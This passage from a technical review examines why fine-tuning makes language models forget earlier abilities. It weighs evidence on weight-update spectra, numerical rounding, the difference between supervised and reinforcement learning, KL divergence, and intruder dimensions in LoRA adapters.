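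An update with a few strong directions and thousands of weak ones can therefore produce both results. The strong directions can raise the top few singular values of W if they align with W's leading directions. The weak ones hardly affect the singular values of W, but they raise the 90% energy count of ΔW into the thousands. Biderman and colleagues also found that the spectrum of W barely changed.

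A model can change substantially while the spectrum of its weights stays almost the same. Altaf added random updates to pretrained weights, matching the size of real fine-tuning updates. The entropy effective rank of W barely changed, even with a random update that cut the model's GSM8K accuracy from 60% to 5%. The real updates were just as large, so size alone can't explain the damage. The damage also depends on which directions the update acts on, as the output formula implies.

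Si and colleagues also compared singular vectors in the same position before and after fine-tuning, and found that the top ones were nearly perpendicular while the lower ones stayed closely aligned. This second finding is harder to accept because *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) reports that the leading singular vectors of pretrained weights remain highly stable.

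The low similarity of the top singular vectors in Si and colleagues' plots could come from vectors swapping positions. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 10 and 9, and fine-tuning raises the second to 11 without turning either vector. The vectors trade places, and both cosine similarities drop from 1 to 0. Swapping doesn't explain why the lower vectors matched so well, since those usually swap or mix more easily. Si and colleagues didn't report searching for each vector's best match at any position, so their result about singular values is more secure than their result about vectors.

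### Numerical precision, update size and training length

Rounding can also distort a measured update. Many models store their weights in bf16, a number format with eight significant binary digits. Near a typical weight of 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a step smaller than 0.00006 rounds back to the old value. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the Adam optimiser changes a weight by roughly 0.00001 per step, so even thousands of steps can leave the weight unchanged. In Altaf's first experiments, which kept the weights in bf16, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed, and the measured update was an artefact of rounding. Altaf discarded those runs and repeated them with the weights in 32-bit precision.

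Biderman and colleagues trained in mixed precision, which normally keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, so their deltas probably avoided the worst of the rounding error. But subtracting two downloaded checkpoints leaves the rounding errors of both in ΔW. These errors act like a small noise matrix and add weak directions to the tail. The smaller the real update, the larger their share of ΔW, and none of the usual rank measures would show this because they all ignore the overall size of ΔW. In three of the thirteen released pairs, Altaf found that rounding might account for much of the count of singular values above 1% of the largest. Two of the three were late stages in the training of OLMo 2, an open model.

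The analysis also requires that one checkpoint descend from the other. Altaf subtracted the main released version of the OLMo 2 1B base model from its instruction-tuned version and got a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, similar to other fine-tuning updates. But the two sets of weights had a cosine similarity of 0.00, so the models did not share an initialisation. With the correct base model, the cosine similarity was 0.995 and the stable rank was 8.0%. The mistake was clear from the cosine similarity between the weights but would not have been detectable from the spectrum of their difference.

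The amount of training also affects the spectrum. When Altaf trained Qwen on about two and a half times as much code, stable rank rose by 2 percentage points. With the number of tokens held fixed, switching between instructions, Wikipedia and code changed it by less than half a point. On SmolLM2-360M, another small model, the choice of data had a somewhat larger effect than the extra training.

The optimiser may also have added to the high counts. Biderman and colleagues used Lion, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step and uses the gradients only to set the direction. Keeping only the signs of a low-rank matrix's entries can produce a matrix of much higher rank. They compared Lion with AdamW, a variant of Adam, on accuracy but not on the rank of the updates.

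### The geometry of the starting model

The update's spectrum may be hard to interpret, but the pretrained model's spectrum might still predict how much the model will forget. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* tested this for the unembedding matrix, using 108 small models with 4 to 75 million parameters outside their embeddings. The models differed in size, batch size, learning rate, weight decay (a pull towards smaller weights) and amount of training text, so their unembedding matrices had very different effective ranks.

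After fine-tuning on Python, the models had similar losses on a sample of their pretraining data, whatever effective rank they had started with. Loss rose slightly more in models with a higher effective rank, but those models also tended to start with a lower loss. If every model ends up at about the same loss, the ones that started lowest must rise the most, so the starting losses alone may explain the small correlation. Models with little weight decay had the lowest effective ranks and tended to have the lowest losses after fine-tuning. This negative result covers only one matrix in very small models, and it leaves open whether the spectrum of ΔW predicts forgetting.

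### Energy and function

The spectrum of a delta also doesn't show which of its directions the new skill depends on. *How Does SAM-3 Adapt?* (2026) examines full fine-tuning of SAM-3, a model that outlines objects in images. The updates to its attention matrices had much of their energy in relatively few directions. The experimenters rebuilt the attention updates for a medical scan task from only their leading directions. Performance improved as they kept more directions but stayed below that of the fully fine-tuned model. The low-energy directions may therefore have contributed to the new skill, but the experimenters rebuilt only the attention updates, so changes elsewhere in the model could explain part of the gap.

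The same uncertainty applies to forgetting. To find out which directions caused the model to lose an ability, researchers have to remove or shrink some of them and test the ability again, or keep the model from using them during training.

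## How supervised and reinforcement updates differ

A model often forgets less when it learns a new task through reinforcement learning than through supervised fine-tuning. Researchers can therefore look for the part of an update that causes forgetting by comparing the weight changes from the two methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers that people or another model wrote. It raises the probability that the model being trained gives to each word of those answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and a reward function scores them, for instance by checking the final number in a maths problem. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

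In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, in dozens of runs with different settings. They compared the best trade-offs that SFT and RL reached between the new task and six older benchmarks. RL left the older scores nearly unchanged as the new skill improved, while SFT lowered them, most of all in maths, where even small gains on the new task came with a sharp drop. The RL runs had no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model.

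RL doesn't always preserve old abilities. In one experiment from *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, 400 steps of RL applied directly to Qwen-2.5-7B cut its safety score from 74.5 to 6.5 and its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 33.9 to 15.2. Random guessing would score about 25 on GPQA, so answer-format problems may explain part of that drop.

### Update size and sparsity

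RL usually changes the weights much less than SFT. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao et al., 2025) reports an average update norm of 10.75 after SFT and 0.01 after DAPO, a common RL algorithm. Part of this gap comes from the learning rate, which was ten times higher for SFT.

RL also seems to leave most weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each stage of training, and counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. They found that 68.5% to 96% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. They suggested that RL may preserve old abilities because it updates so few weights.

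They also retrained two models, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models scored at least as well as the originals, and every weight matched to within 0.0001. The match is less impressive than it sounds because 0.0001 is close to the spacing between neighbouring bf16 values for a typical weight.

Rounding explains much of the sparsity. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision instead of bf16, the models performed the same but the sparsity disappeared. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a test for unchanged weights that allows for bf16 spacing, and found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after RL. Most of this sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. The sparsity mostly reflects how small the changes are, so it is unlikely that RL forgets less because it changes fewer weights.

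Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't explain where the visible changes occur. They compared five RL runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in either. In one layer, this overlap averaged 55% to 60%, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes also tended to fall outside the "principal weights", the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the pretrained matrix.

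According to their theory, each RL step stays close to the current model's behaviour, and the structure of the pretrained weights steers this small step away from the principal directions. But rounding could produce at least some of the same pattern. Neighbouring bf16 values are further apart for large numbers, so a small change is more likely to show up in a small weight than in a large one. Two runs from the same model start with the same small weights, so rounding could make their visible changes overlap. It could also make the changes appear to avoid the principal weights, which are usually large.

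To test their theory, Zhu and colleagues rotated the weights of two layers without changing the model's function. The overlap between runs fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. They take this as strong causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers the updates. However, the rotation also changes which entries are small and what each position in the matrix represents. Two updates with the same effect on the model could then appear in different positions, so the test doesn't separate their theory from the rounding explanation.

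### Full rank and one dominant direction

Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. Cai and colleagues found that a single direction of the update could recover nearly all of the improvement in reasoning. Both findings can be true because algebraic rank counts every nonzero singular value, however small.

A sparse update can have full rank. The identity matrix, for example, has only one nonzero entry in each row. Rounding can turn a rank-one update into a nearly full-rank one. When the intended changes are small, bf16 records them only where the existing weight in W₀ is small enough, which leaves gaps scattered across the stored update.

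For the one-direction test, Cai and colleagues took the strongest rank-one piece of each matrix's ΔW, scaled it up to match the norm of the whole update, and added it to the starting model. The table shows each resulting model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy. Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger one, and in the on-policy version the model being trained writes the answers. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

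| Training | Average update norm | Strongest direction's share of the norm | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |

In the RL update, the strongest direction has 19.3% of the norm, or about 3.7% of the energy (0.193²), and the other directions hold the remaining 96%. In a 4,096-wide square matrix of noise, the strongest direction would have about 3% of the norm, so the RL direction clearly stands out from noise.

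To match the norm of the whole update, however, the strongest RL direction has to be made about five times as strong as it is in the trained model. When Cai and colleagues varied the scale, accuracy peaked at about 0.7 of the full norm, still more than three times the direction's original strength. The test therefore shows that this direction is enough when amplified, but it doesn't show that the other directions do nothing. Several other strong directions also improved reasoning when tested alone, so they may have similar effects. If so, strengthening one can make up for the loss of the rest.

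A single direction may be enough because the new behaviour depends heavily on how an answer starts. Cai and colleagues had the rank-one model write the first 20 tokens of each answer and the original model write the rest. The combination was nearly as accurate as the fully trained model. They conclude that the original model could already reason well but often began its answers badly.

The SFT result is less informative. Matching the norm of the SFT update requires multiplying the singular value of its strongest direction by about 13, from roughly 0.8 to 10.75, which probably broke the model. The same starting model scored 62% on MATH-500 after only 5% of its RL training, so a model with 2.5% of the SFT model's accuracy is probably worse than one with no update.

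In the table, the accuracy recovered falls steadily as the update norm rises, but it doesn't follow the strongest direction's share of the norm. Ordinary distillation has the second-largest share and the worst result. The size of the update may therefore explain the differences better than its concentration in one direction, although the distilled model also started from a different point than the others.

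Keeping the strongest 90% of the SFT update's directions recovered only 47% of the accuracy, even though the discarded directions should hold well under 1% of the energy. This test involves almost no rescaling, so it gives better evidence that SFT spreads the new skill over many directions.

None of these tests measured forgetting. Cai and colleagues suggest that the concentrated structure of RL updates may be why RL preserves old abilities, but they scored their edited models on reasoning tasks, not on abilities the models might have lost. The tests therefore leave open whether the direction that improves reasoning also causes what little forgetting there is.

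### Rotation of the singular vectors

Zhu and colleagues also compared the singular vectors and singular values of W₀ and W₁. After RL, the leading singular subspaces had rotated only slightly and the singular values were almost unchanged. SFT rotated the subspaces much more and changed the singular values more. In one comparison, the SFT and RL models started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and had similar maths scores, so the difference wasn't just a result of one model learning more.

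It could still be a result of update size. A theorem that Zhu and colleagues use in their own argument limits the angle θ by which the leading k directions can turn:

sin θ ≤ (largest singular value of ΔW) / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

The denominator is the gap between the k-th and next singular values of W₀. If this gap is 1, the average norms and shares that Cai and colleagues measured give a largest singular value of about 0.002 for the RL update and 0.83 for the SFT update. The angle is then at most about 0.1° for RL and 56° for SFT, though the actual angles may be smaller. A small enough update therefore can't turn the leading directions far, whatever procedure produced it. Two models with the same maths scores can still differ in update size.

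*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* followed the two procedures in sequence. The experimenters fully fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B on several tasks, including a card game in which the model must combine four cards to make 24. During training, a jack, queen or king counted as 10. In the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The experimenters saved checkpoints throughout SFT and started RL from many of them. The table shows accuracy for Qwen, in percent:

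| SFT checkpoint | Training rules, before RL | Changed rules, before RL | Changed rules, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| 400 | 32.5 | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| 1,100 | 57.3 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| 1,600 | 67.5 | 12.8 | 9.8 |

As SFT continued, Qwen got better at the game it was trained on and worse at the version with changed rules. RL recovered some of the lost accuracy when it started from the middle SFT checkpoints, but lowered accuracy when it started from early or late ones. The experimenters attribute this to RL needing a mixture of right and wrong answers to learn from. The test had 234 problems, so each score has a standard error of about two points, and the overall pattern is more reliable than any single difference.

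On the card game, part of what the model lost was an ability it had gained earlier in fine-tuning, which isn't quite forgetting in the usual sense. A broader experiment comes closer to that. Training Qwen-2.5-7B on worked solutions to reasoning problems lowered its average on six other benchmarks from 55.3 to 51.1, and RL on maths problems then raised it to 54.6. For a three-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 46.4 to 42.0, then rose to 43.6.

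To find out which part of the weights mattered in the card game, the researchers combined the SVDs of different checkpoints. Restoring earlier singular values in a later model barely changed performance, but restoring earlier singular vectors while keeping the later singular values changed it much more. In LLaMA, restoring the top 768 vectors or the last 1,024 brought back accuracy on the changed rules after SFT. Restoring the top 2,560 sharply reduced accuracy on the training rules. Qwen's accuracy on the changed rules was less sensitive to these replacements. Undoing the rotation of the singular vectors from the RL stage reduced LLaMA's accuracy on both versions of the game.

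The experimenters conclude that rotation matters more than singular values, but their test makes this result almost inevitable. The singular values hardly differed between checkpoints, so combining all the earlier vectors with the later values almost recreates the earlier matrix. This effectively undoes the training, and the model should return to its earlier behaviour. The partial restorations are more informative because they suggest where in the spectrum the change matters, though they create combinations of vectors that neither checkpoint had.

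The rotations were also similar after SFT and RL. The paper plots the full set of angles for only one matrix, where the SFT and RL curves overlapped. In a separate measurement, the leading 256 input directions turned by about one degree or less in both stages. The paper describes the relationship between rotation and forgetting as a correlation and leaves the mechanism open. Blocking SFT updates along the top singular directions gave slightly better accuracy on the changed rules at most checkpoints.

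These changes are much smaller than the SFT distortions Zhu and colleagues found. The learning rate may be one reason, since SFT on the card game used 0.000001, a tenth of the rate in Cai and colleagues' SFT run. SFT evidently doesn't have to distort the spectrum, and a model can lose accuracy outside its training task even without that distortion.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

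Shenfeld and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the model's outputs instead of its weights. They measure how far fine-tuning has shifted the probabilities of answers to the new task, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) log[π₀(y)/π(y)]

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of an answer y under the starting model and the tuned model. The divergence is zero if the two probabilities are equal for every answer, and it is large if the tuned model almost never gives answers that the starting model often gave.

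Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. The starting model gives each a probability of 0.4 and gives wrong answers a total of 0.2. After training, one model gives A and B 0.495 each, while another gives A 0.98 and B 0.01. Both models are right 99% of the time, but their KL divergences from the starting model are 0.43 and 1.72. RL tends to produce the first kind of model, because it rewards any correct answer the model already gives. SFT on examples that always use A produces the second.

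Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea on a small network that had learned to classify pictures of digits and clothes. They trained it further to say whether a digit was odd or even, accepting any digit of the right parity as correct, and measured how much it had forgotten about clothes. In this network, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and RL (R² = 0.96, the commonly quoted figure). In their language models, R² was 0.71.

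They compared KL divergence with other possible predictors in the same small network:

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0.96 |
| KL divergence with the two models swapped | 0.93 |
| Largest singular value of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Squared weight changes, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (squared distance) | 0.55 |
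| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Large weight changes sometimes caused less forgetting than small ones. Algebraic rank couldn't predict forgetting because every procedure produced full-rank updates. Shenfeld and colleagues did not report results for effective rank, rotation or the overlap between the update and old inputs, so their table is evidence against a few simple weight measures but doesn't rule out other spectral measures.

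Researchers also changed the training data to test whether the training procedure itself caused the difference in forgetting. For a small network, they worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the lowest possible KL divergence. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model gave about the same trade-off as RL. RL is therefore unlikely to protect the weights in a way that SFT can't reproduce.

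Another experiment compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. Two used answers that the model wrote during training, and two used answers from elsewhere. One method in each pair also trained on wrong answers as negative examples. The two methods that used the model's own answers forgot less and had lower KL divergence, whether or not they used negative examples. Shenfeld and colleagues also proved, for a simplified class of models, that RL converges to the perfect solution with the smallest KL divergence from the start. (The proof uses the divergence with the two models swapped.)

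*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and the loss on other tasks was 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27 for a straight-line fit). The estimates used only 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the correlation. The paper still found that RL caused smaller KL shifts and less forgetting than SFT, and that SFT on answers produced by RL reduced forgetting.

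### Whether the spectrum explains the difference

KL divergence measures one effect of the change in weights, so the two aren't strictly competing explanations. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a shift on the new task should disrupt old ones. Input directions shared by the new and old tasks are probably part of the answer, but they don't explain why the shift on the new task alone predicts forgetting so well.

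Current evidence suggests that the spectral differences between SFT and RL accompany the difference in forgetting but don't explain it. Training on the model's own answers could lead to both a smaller update and less forgetting, because answers that already have high probability under the model require smaller corrections. A smaller update would limit how far the singular vectors can turn. No experiment here has matched SFT and RL updates in size and tested whether their remaining spectral differences predict forgetting.

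The evidence for KL divergence as an explanation of forgetting is stronger than the evidence for the spectral explanation, because Shenfeld and colleagues changed the training labels and forgetting changed as they predicted. However, the clearest version of their test used a small image network, and the relationship was weaker in language models. A comparable test of the spectral explanation would change particular directions of an update while keeping its size fixed, then measure the abilities the model had before training.

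## Shrinking new dominant directions in LoRA models

Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the singular values of intruder dimensions in trained LoRA models and measured how much of the old performance returned. Intruder dimensions are singular vectors with large singular values in the tuned matrix that match none in the pretrained matrix. Shrinking them reversed a third or more of the forgetting in some models, with almost no loss of performance on the new task. In most models, though, more than half of the forgetting remained.

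### Finding an intruder dimension

To count intruders, the researchers take the k output-side singular vectors of W₁ with the largest singular values. For each vector, they compute the highest cosine similarity to any output-side singular vector of W₀. The vector counts as an intruder if this similarity is below a threshold ε. The standard settings are k = 10 and ε = 0.5.

A vector that mixes 4,096 old singular vectors evenly has a cosine of only 1/64 with each, and a random vector's best match has a cosine of about 0.06. A threshold of 0.5 is much higher, so the intruder count can include vectors that have only mixed with a few neighbours. For example, a vector spread evenly over five old singular vectors has a cosine of 0.45 with each, so it counts as an intruder even though it is made entirely from those five. *Beyond LoRA* (2026) plots the count for every threshold from 0 to 1, for a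 language model and an image model, which makes the result less dependent on one cutoff.

The simplest way to create an intruder is to add a rank-one piece in a random direction to W₀ and make it stronger than anything already there. Its direction then becomes a leading singular vector of the new matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues argue that LoRA training creates similar conditions. With plain gradient descent, the first steps of full fine-tuning and LoRA are

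full: ΔW = −ηG

LoRA: ΔW = −η(α/r)² G AᵀA

where η is the learning rate and G is the gradient for the full matrix. The factor AᵀA has rank at most r, so LoRA's first step can only respond to the r random input directions in A.

Multiplying B by A can also make the singular values of an update more unequal. If B and A each have two singular values in the ratio 3 to 1, and their directions line up, the singular values of the product are in the ratio 9 to 1. To test this effect, the researchers set all of A's singular values to 1, froze A, and trained only B. The number of intruders near the top of the spectrum fell sharply.

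### Which models have intruders

Most of the experiments used RoBERTa-base fine-tuned on six classification tasks. The researchers aimed for equal accuracy across methods, but scores differed by about one point on four tasks and about four points on the other two (SIQA and Winogrande). LoRA models with ranks of 1 and 8 had many intruders, while those with a rank of 64 had few or none. Full fine-tuning produced almost none. The counts were nearly the same across five random seeds.

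The learning rate varied along with rank in these runs. The researchers kept α at 2r and held the product of α and the learning rate fixed, which gives a learning rate of 0.0012 at r = 1 and about 0.00002 at r = 64. This should work much like dividing the update by r, which keeps the best learning rate roughly independent of rank, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains. But the high-rank models had more directions available and also took smaller steps in each one, so the comparison can't show which of these prevented the intruders.

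A separate experiment varied only the learning rate, for r = 8 on MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Higher learning rates produced more intruders, though test accuracy after five passes through the data was similar. At learning rates below those compared, training converged more slowly and had difficulty reaching the best accuracy. The number of intruders also rose with the amount of training data at r = 8, but levelled off at r = 1. During training, intruders gradually grew stronger, moved up the spectrum and changed direction.

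The models with α = 8, which forgot more, had many intruders even at high ranks. Four LoRA variants also had intruders on MNLI, especially PiSSA, which starts its adapters from the strongest singular vectors of W₀. Each variant ran with its default settings, so differences between them may partly reflect the learning rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRA variants work best at different learning rates. When each method had a suitable rate, nine variants and ordinary LoRA performed within 1–2% of each other on the tasks they were trained for.

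Shuttleworth and colleagues also analysed published checkpoints of larger models, LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B, including those from Biderman and colleagues' study. LoRA models again had more intruders than fully fine-tuned ones, except that the model fully fine-tuned on code instructions had a similar number to the LoRA models for the same data when the count included directions with smaller singular values. The researchers suggest that code is so different from the pretraining text that it forces larger changes. Mixing between singular vectors with similar singular values may also have contributed, since it is more common among the smaller ones.

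RoBERTa dates from 2019 and the two LLaMA models from 2023, so it matters whether newer models behave the same way. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, trained adapters for several newer models, using the same definition of an intruder and α = 2r. At r = 256, the share of layers with at least one intruder varied widely:

| Model | Layers with intruders |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0% |
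| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 8–17% |
| Mamba-2.8b | 45% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 91% |

Intruders also appear in Mamba, which doesn't use attention, so they aren't specific to models that do. The results for OLMo-2 and Mistral show that a high rank by itself neither causes nor prevents intruders. Xie and Alanwar attribute the variation to differences in how strong an update must be to produce an intruder, a threshold they calculate from each layer's pretrained spectrum.

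### The correlation with forgetting

In RoBERTa, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.971 with forgetting, measured by the loss on text like the pretraining data. In Llama-2-7B, it was 0.59. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order. The number of intruders had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy on the new task in either model.

The RoBERTa figure is less conclusive than it looks. It comes from the experiment that varied the learning rate, and the reported p-values correspond to only 15 measurements, taken at different points in a few training runs. A higher learning rate and longer training would both tend to increase the size of the update and the number of intruders, so almost anything that grows with the size of the update could show a similar correlation with forgetting.

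The Llama-2 correlation was much weaker. It is also a broader test, because its 30 measurements come from models with different ranks and training data. Neither correlation shows whether the intruders themselves cause the damage.

### The scaling experiment

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed their strength after training. In each matrix that had an intruder, they took the strongest one and replaced the tuned weights with

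W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Here σᵢ is the intruder's singular value, and uᵢ and vᵢ are its output and input directions. Setting λ = 1 leaves the model unchanged, λ = 0.5 halves the intruder's strength, and λ = 0 removes it. The edit involves no further training, so the learning rate and the number of training steps can't confound its effect.

For each edit, the table gives the relative change in accuracy on the new task and the share of forgetting removed. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, and in FEVER, it judges whether evidence supports a claim. The Llama models were trained on MetaMath, a set of maths problems with solutions, or on Magicoder's code instructions.

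| Model and data | Rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting removed, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting removed, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1 | −0.6% | 11.0% | −8.3% | 14.5% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 8 | −0.2% | 14.5% | −1.9% | 23.1% |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 1 | −0.4% | 28.9% | −4.4% | 35.8% |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 8 | 0.0% | 33.2% | −1.6% | 50.6% |
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 1 | +0.6% | 8.7% | −4.2% | 11.8% |
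| RoBERTa, FEVER | 8 | +1.3% | 9.7% | −1.0% | 15.3% |
| Llama-2, MetaMath | 16 | −2.7% | 28.2% | −15.0% | 46.5% |
| Llama-2, MetaMath | 64 | +0.3% | 14.2% | −5.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2, MetaMath | 256 | +0.5% | 15.5% | −0.1% | 33.3% |
| Llama-2, Magicoder | 16 | −0.1% | 13.2% | −1.6% | 37.5% |
| Llama-2, Magicoder | 64 | +0.3% | 4.3% | −5.0% | 12.7% |
| Llama-2, Magicoder | 256 | −0.9% | 7.0% | −4.3% | 12.8% |

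The most striking result came from the r = 256 model for MetaMath, which at λ = 0.3 lost 0.1% of its accuracy and forgot a third less. The trade-off was worse for the r = 16 model for the same data, which lost 15% of its accuracy. With a milder edit (λ = 0.7), no model lost more than 2.7% of its accuracy, and all of them forgot less.

Raising λ to 1.5 in the RoBERTa models, which made the intruders stronger, increased forgetting a lot but left accuracy on the new task about the same. This suggests that LoRA had already made these directions stronger than the new task needed.

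As a control, the researchers scaled a neighbouring singular vector that came from the pretrained matrix. Shrinking it increased forgetting and reduced accuracy on the new task more than shrinking the intruder did, so shrinking just any strong direction doesn't give the same benefit. But this control is easy to pass, because the pretrained model presumably relied on its own strong directions and would perform worse without them.

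Shrinking an intruder usually moves the matrix back towards W₀, and almost any edit that does this might reduce forgetting. Showing that intruders are especially harmful therefore requires a stricter control, in which an equally large part of ΔW that isn't an intruder is shrunk by the same amount. Xie and Alanwar later did a version of this comparison for whole layers, with the update size held equal, and found much more forgetting in the layers where their theory predicted intruders.

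### How much of the forgetting intruders cause

The paper's abstract describes LoRA's forgetting as "vastly localized" to the intruder dimension. The scaling experiment doesn't support such a strong claim. At λ = 0.3, the median edit in the table removed about 26% of the forgetting. The largest reduction at any setting in the tables was 52%, for RoBERTa on QQP with r = 8 and λ = 0.1.

These numbers could understate the role of intruders, because the experiment changed only one per matrix and a matrix can have several. The edit also shifts the other singular vectors slightly, since they must all stay perpendicular. Shuttleworth and colleagues give both as reasons why removing the top intruder doesn't restore a model's original performance.

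Shrinking an intruder can also remove strength that came from pretraining, because an intruder is a singular vector of the whole tuned matrix, which includes W₀. Suppose the pretrained matrix already had a strength of 2 between vᵢ and uᵢ, and fine-tuning raised it to 10. Setting λ to 0.2 restores the old strength, but setting it to 0 removes the pretrained strength too. This may explain why stronger edits eventually stopped helping. In all three r = 1 models, λ = 0.1 removed slightly less forgetting than λ = 0.3.

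Some forgetting also happens without intruders. An earlier version of the paper compared RoBERTa models with similar accuracy on the new task and found a U-shaped relationship between rank and forgetting. The LoRA models forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model at r = 1 and r = 768, and less at r = 8 and r = 64. The r = 1 model had many intruders, which fits the theory. The researchers suggest that the r = 768 model forgot for a different reason, overfitting to the new task. The r = 8 model also had intruders, yet it forgot less than the fully fine-tuned model, which had almost none.

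The U-shape also means that effective rank can't explain forgetting on its own. For MNLI, the r = 1 and r = 64 updates both had a much lower effective rank than the full fine-tuning update, yet the r = 1 model forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model and the r = 64 model forgot less.

### Six tasks in sequence

If each round of LoRA training adds intruders, the damage should build up over several tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested this by training RoBERTa on six tasks in turn: MNLI, QQP, SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive), SIQA (questions about social situations), Winogrande and FEVER. After each task, they merged the adapter into the weights and started the next task with a new adapter.

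Before testing the model on a task, the researchers retrained its classification head, the small final layer that turns the model's internal features into an answer. The test therefore measures whether the features are still useful for the task, not whether the model could still do the task without retraining.

LoRA matched full fine-tuning right after each task, but low-rank models forgot more of the earlier tasks as training continued. On the first three tasks, the r = 1 model ended up worse than the original RoBERTa with a retrained head. Higher-rank models forgot less and behaved more like the fully fine-tuned model, and they outperformed it on MNLI. With α = 8, models of every rank did worse than the original model on the first two tasks. Intruders accumulated in the LoRA models over the sequence, while the fully fine-tuned model kept most of its original singular vectors.

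A later experiment had the opposite result. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT-base, a model of similar size, on a sequence of language tasks in five repeated runs. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But LoRA's final average accuracy was lower, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%. Since LoRA had forgotten almost nothing, it must have learned the tasks less well. The RoBERTa models learned each task about equally well under both methods, so they allow a fairer comparison of forgetting.

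Rank also doesn't always affect forgetting when a model is trained on a sequence of tasks. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* found nearly the same forgetting for ranks from 1 to 32 when the tasks used sufficiently different directions. On real benchmarks, forgetting varied somewhat more across ranks, with a standard deviation of 10–19% of the mean. The paper attributes the small effect of rank to the low effective rank of the gradients, which meant that raising the limit on rank made little difference. If that is right, the harm from a low rank depends on the tasks and on whether training uses the extra directions that a higher rank allows.

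### Learning rate as an alternative explanation

Intruders become more common as the learning rate rises, but a high learning rate also increases forgetting in fully fine-tuned models. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained small models with six million parameters on English until they reached a fixed loss, then on Spanish until they reached the same loss. Models trained on Spanish with a lower learning rate forgot less English, though further reductions helped less. All the models learned Spanish equally well, so the difference can't be explained by some having learned less.

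Shuttleworth and colleagues anticipated the objection that their results depend on their choice of settings. They took their learning rates from earlier work and the defaults in common software, and they also found intruders in models that other people had trained. This shows that intruders are common in practice, but not whether they matter when the learning rate is low enough.

The two explanations can both be true, since intruders may be one way that a high learning rate causes forgetting. The scaling experiment supports this, because changing an intruder changed how much a model forgot when its learning rate was already fixed. But a high learning rate must also do damage in other ways, because it also harms full fine-tuning, which rarely produces intruders.

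The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning also depends on the learning rate. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced Biderman and colleagues' finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less, but only when each method used the single learning rate that was best for learning. Across a range of learning rates, there was always a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that learned more and forgot less than LoRA. The experimenters plotted this trade-off for GPT-2, using the pretraining optimiser for both methods.

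*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found little difference in forgetting between full fine-tuning and LoRA in Qwen2.5-1.5B when the two methods learned equally well. On MMLU, the model learned the answers to 168 new questions with either method. It forgot 21.4% of the answers it had known before with full fine-tuning and 20.1% with LoRA. On MedQA, LoRA did slightly worse, with 50.4% forgotten compared with 46.5% for full fine-tuning.

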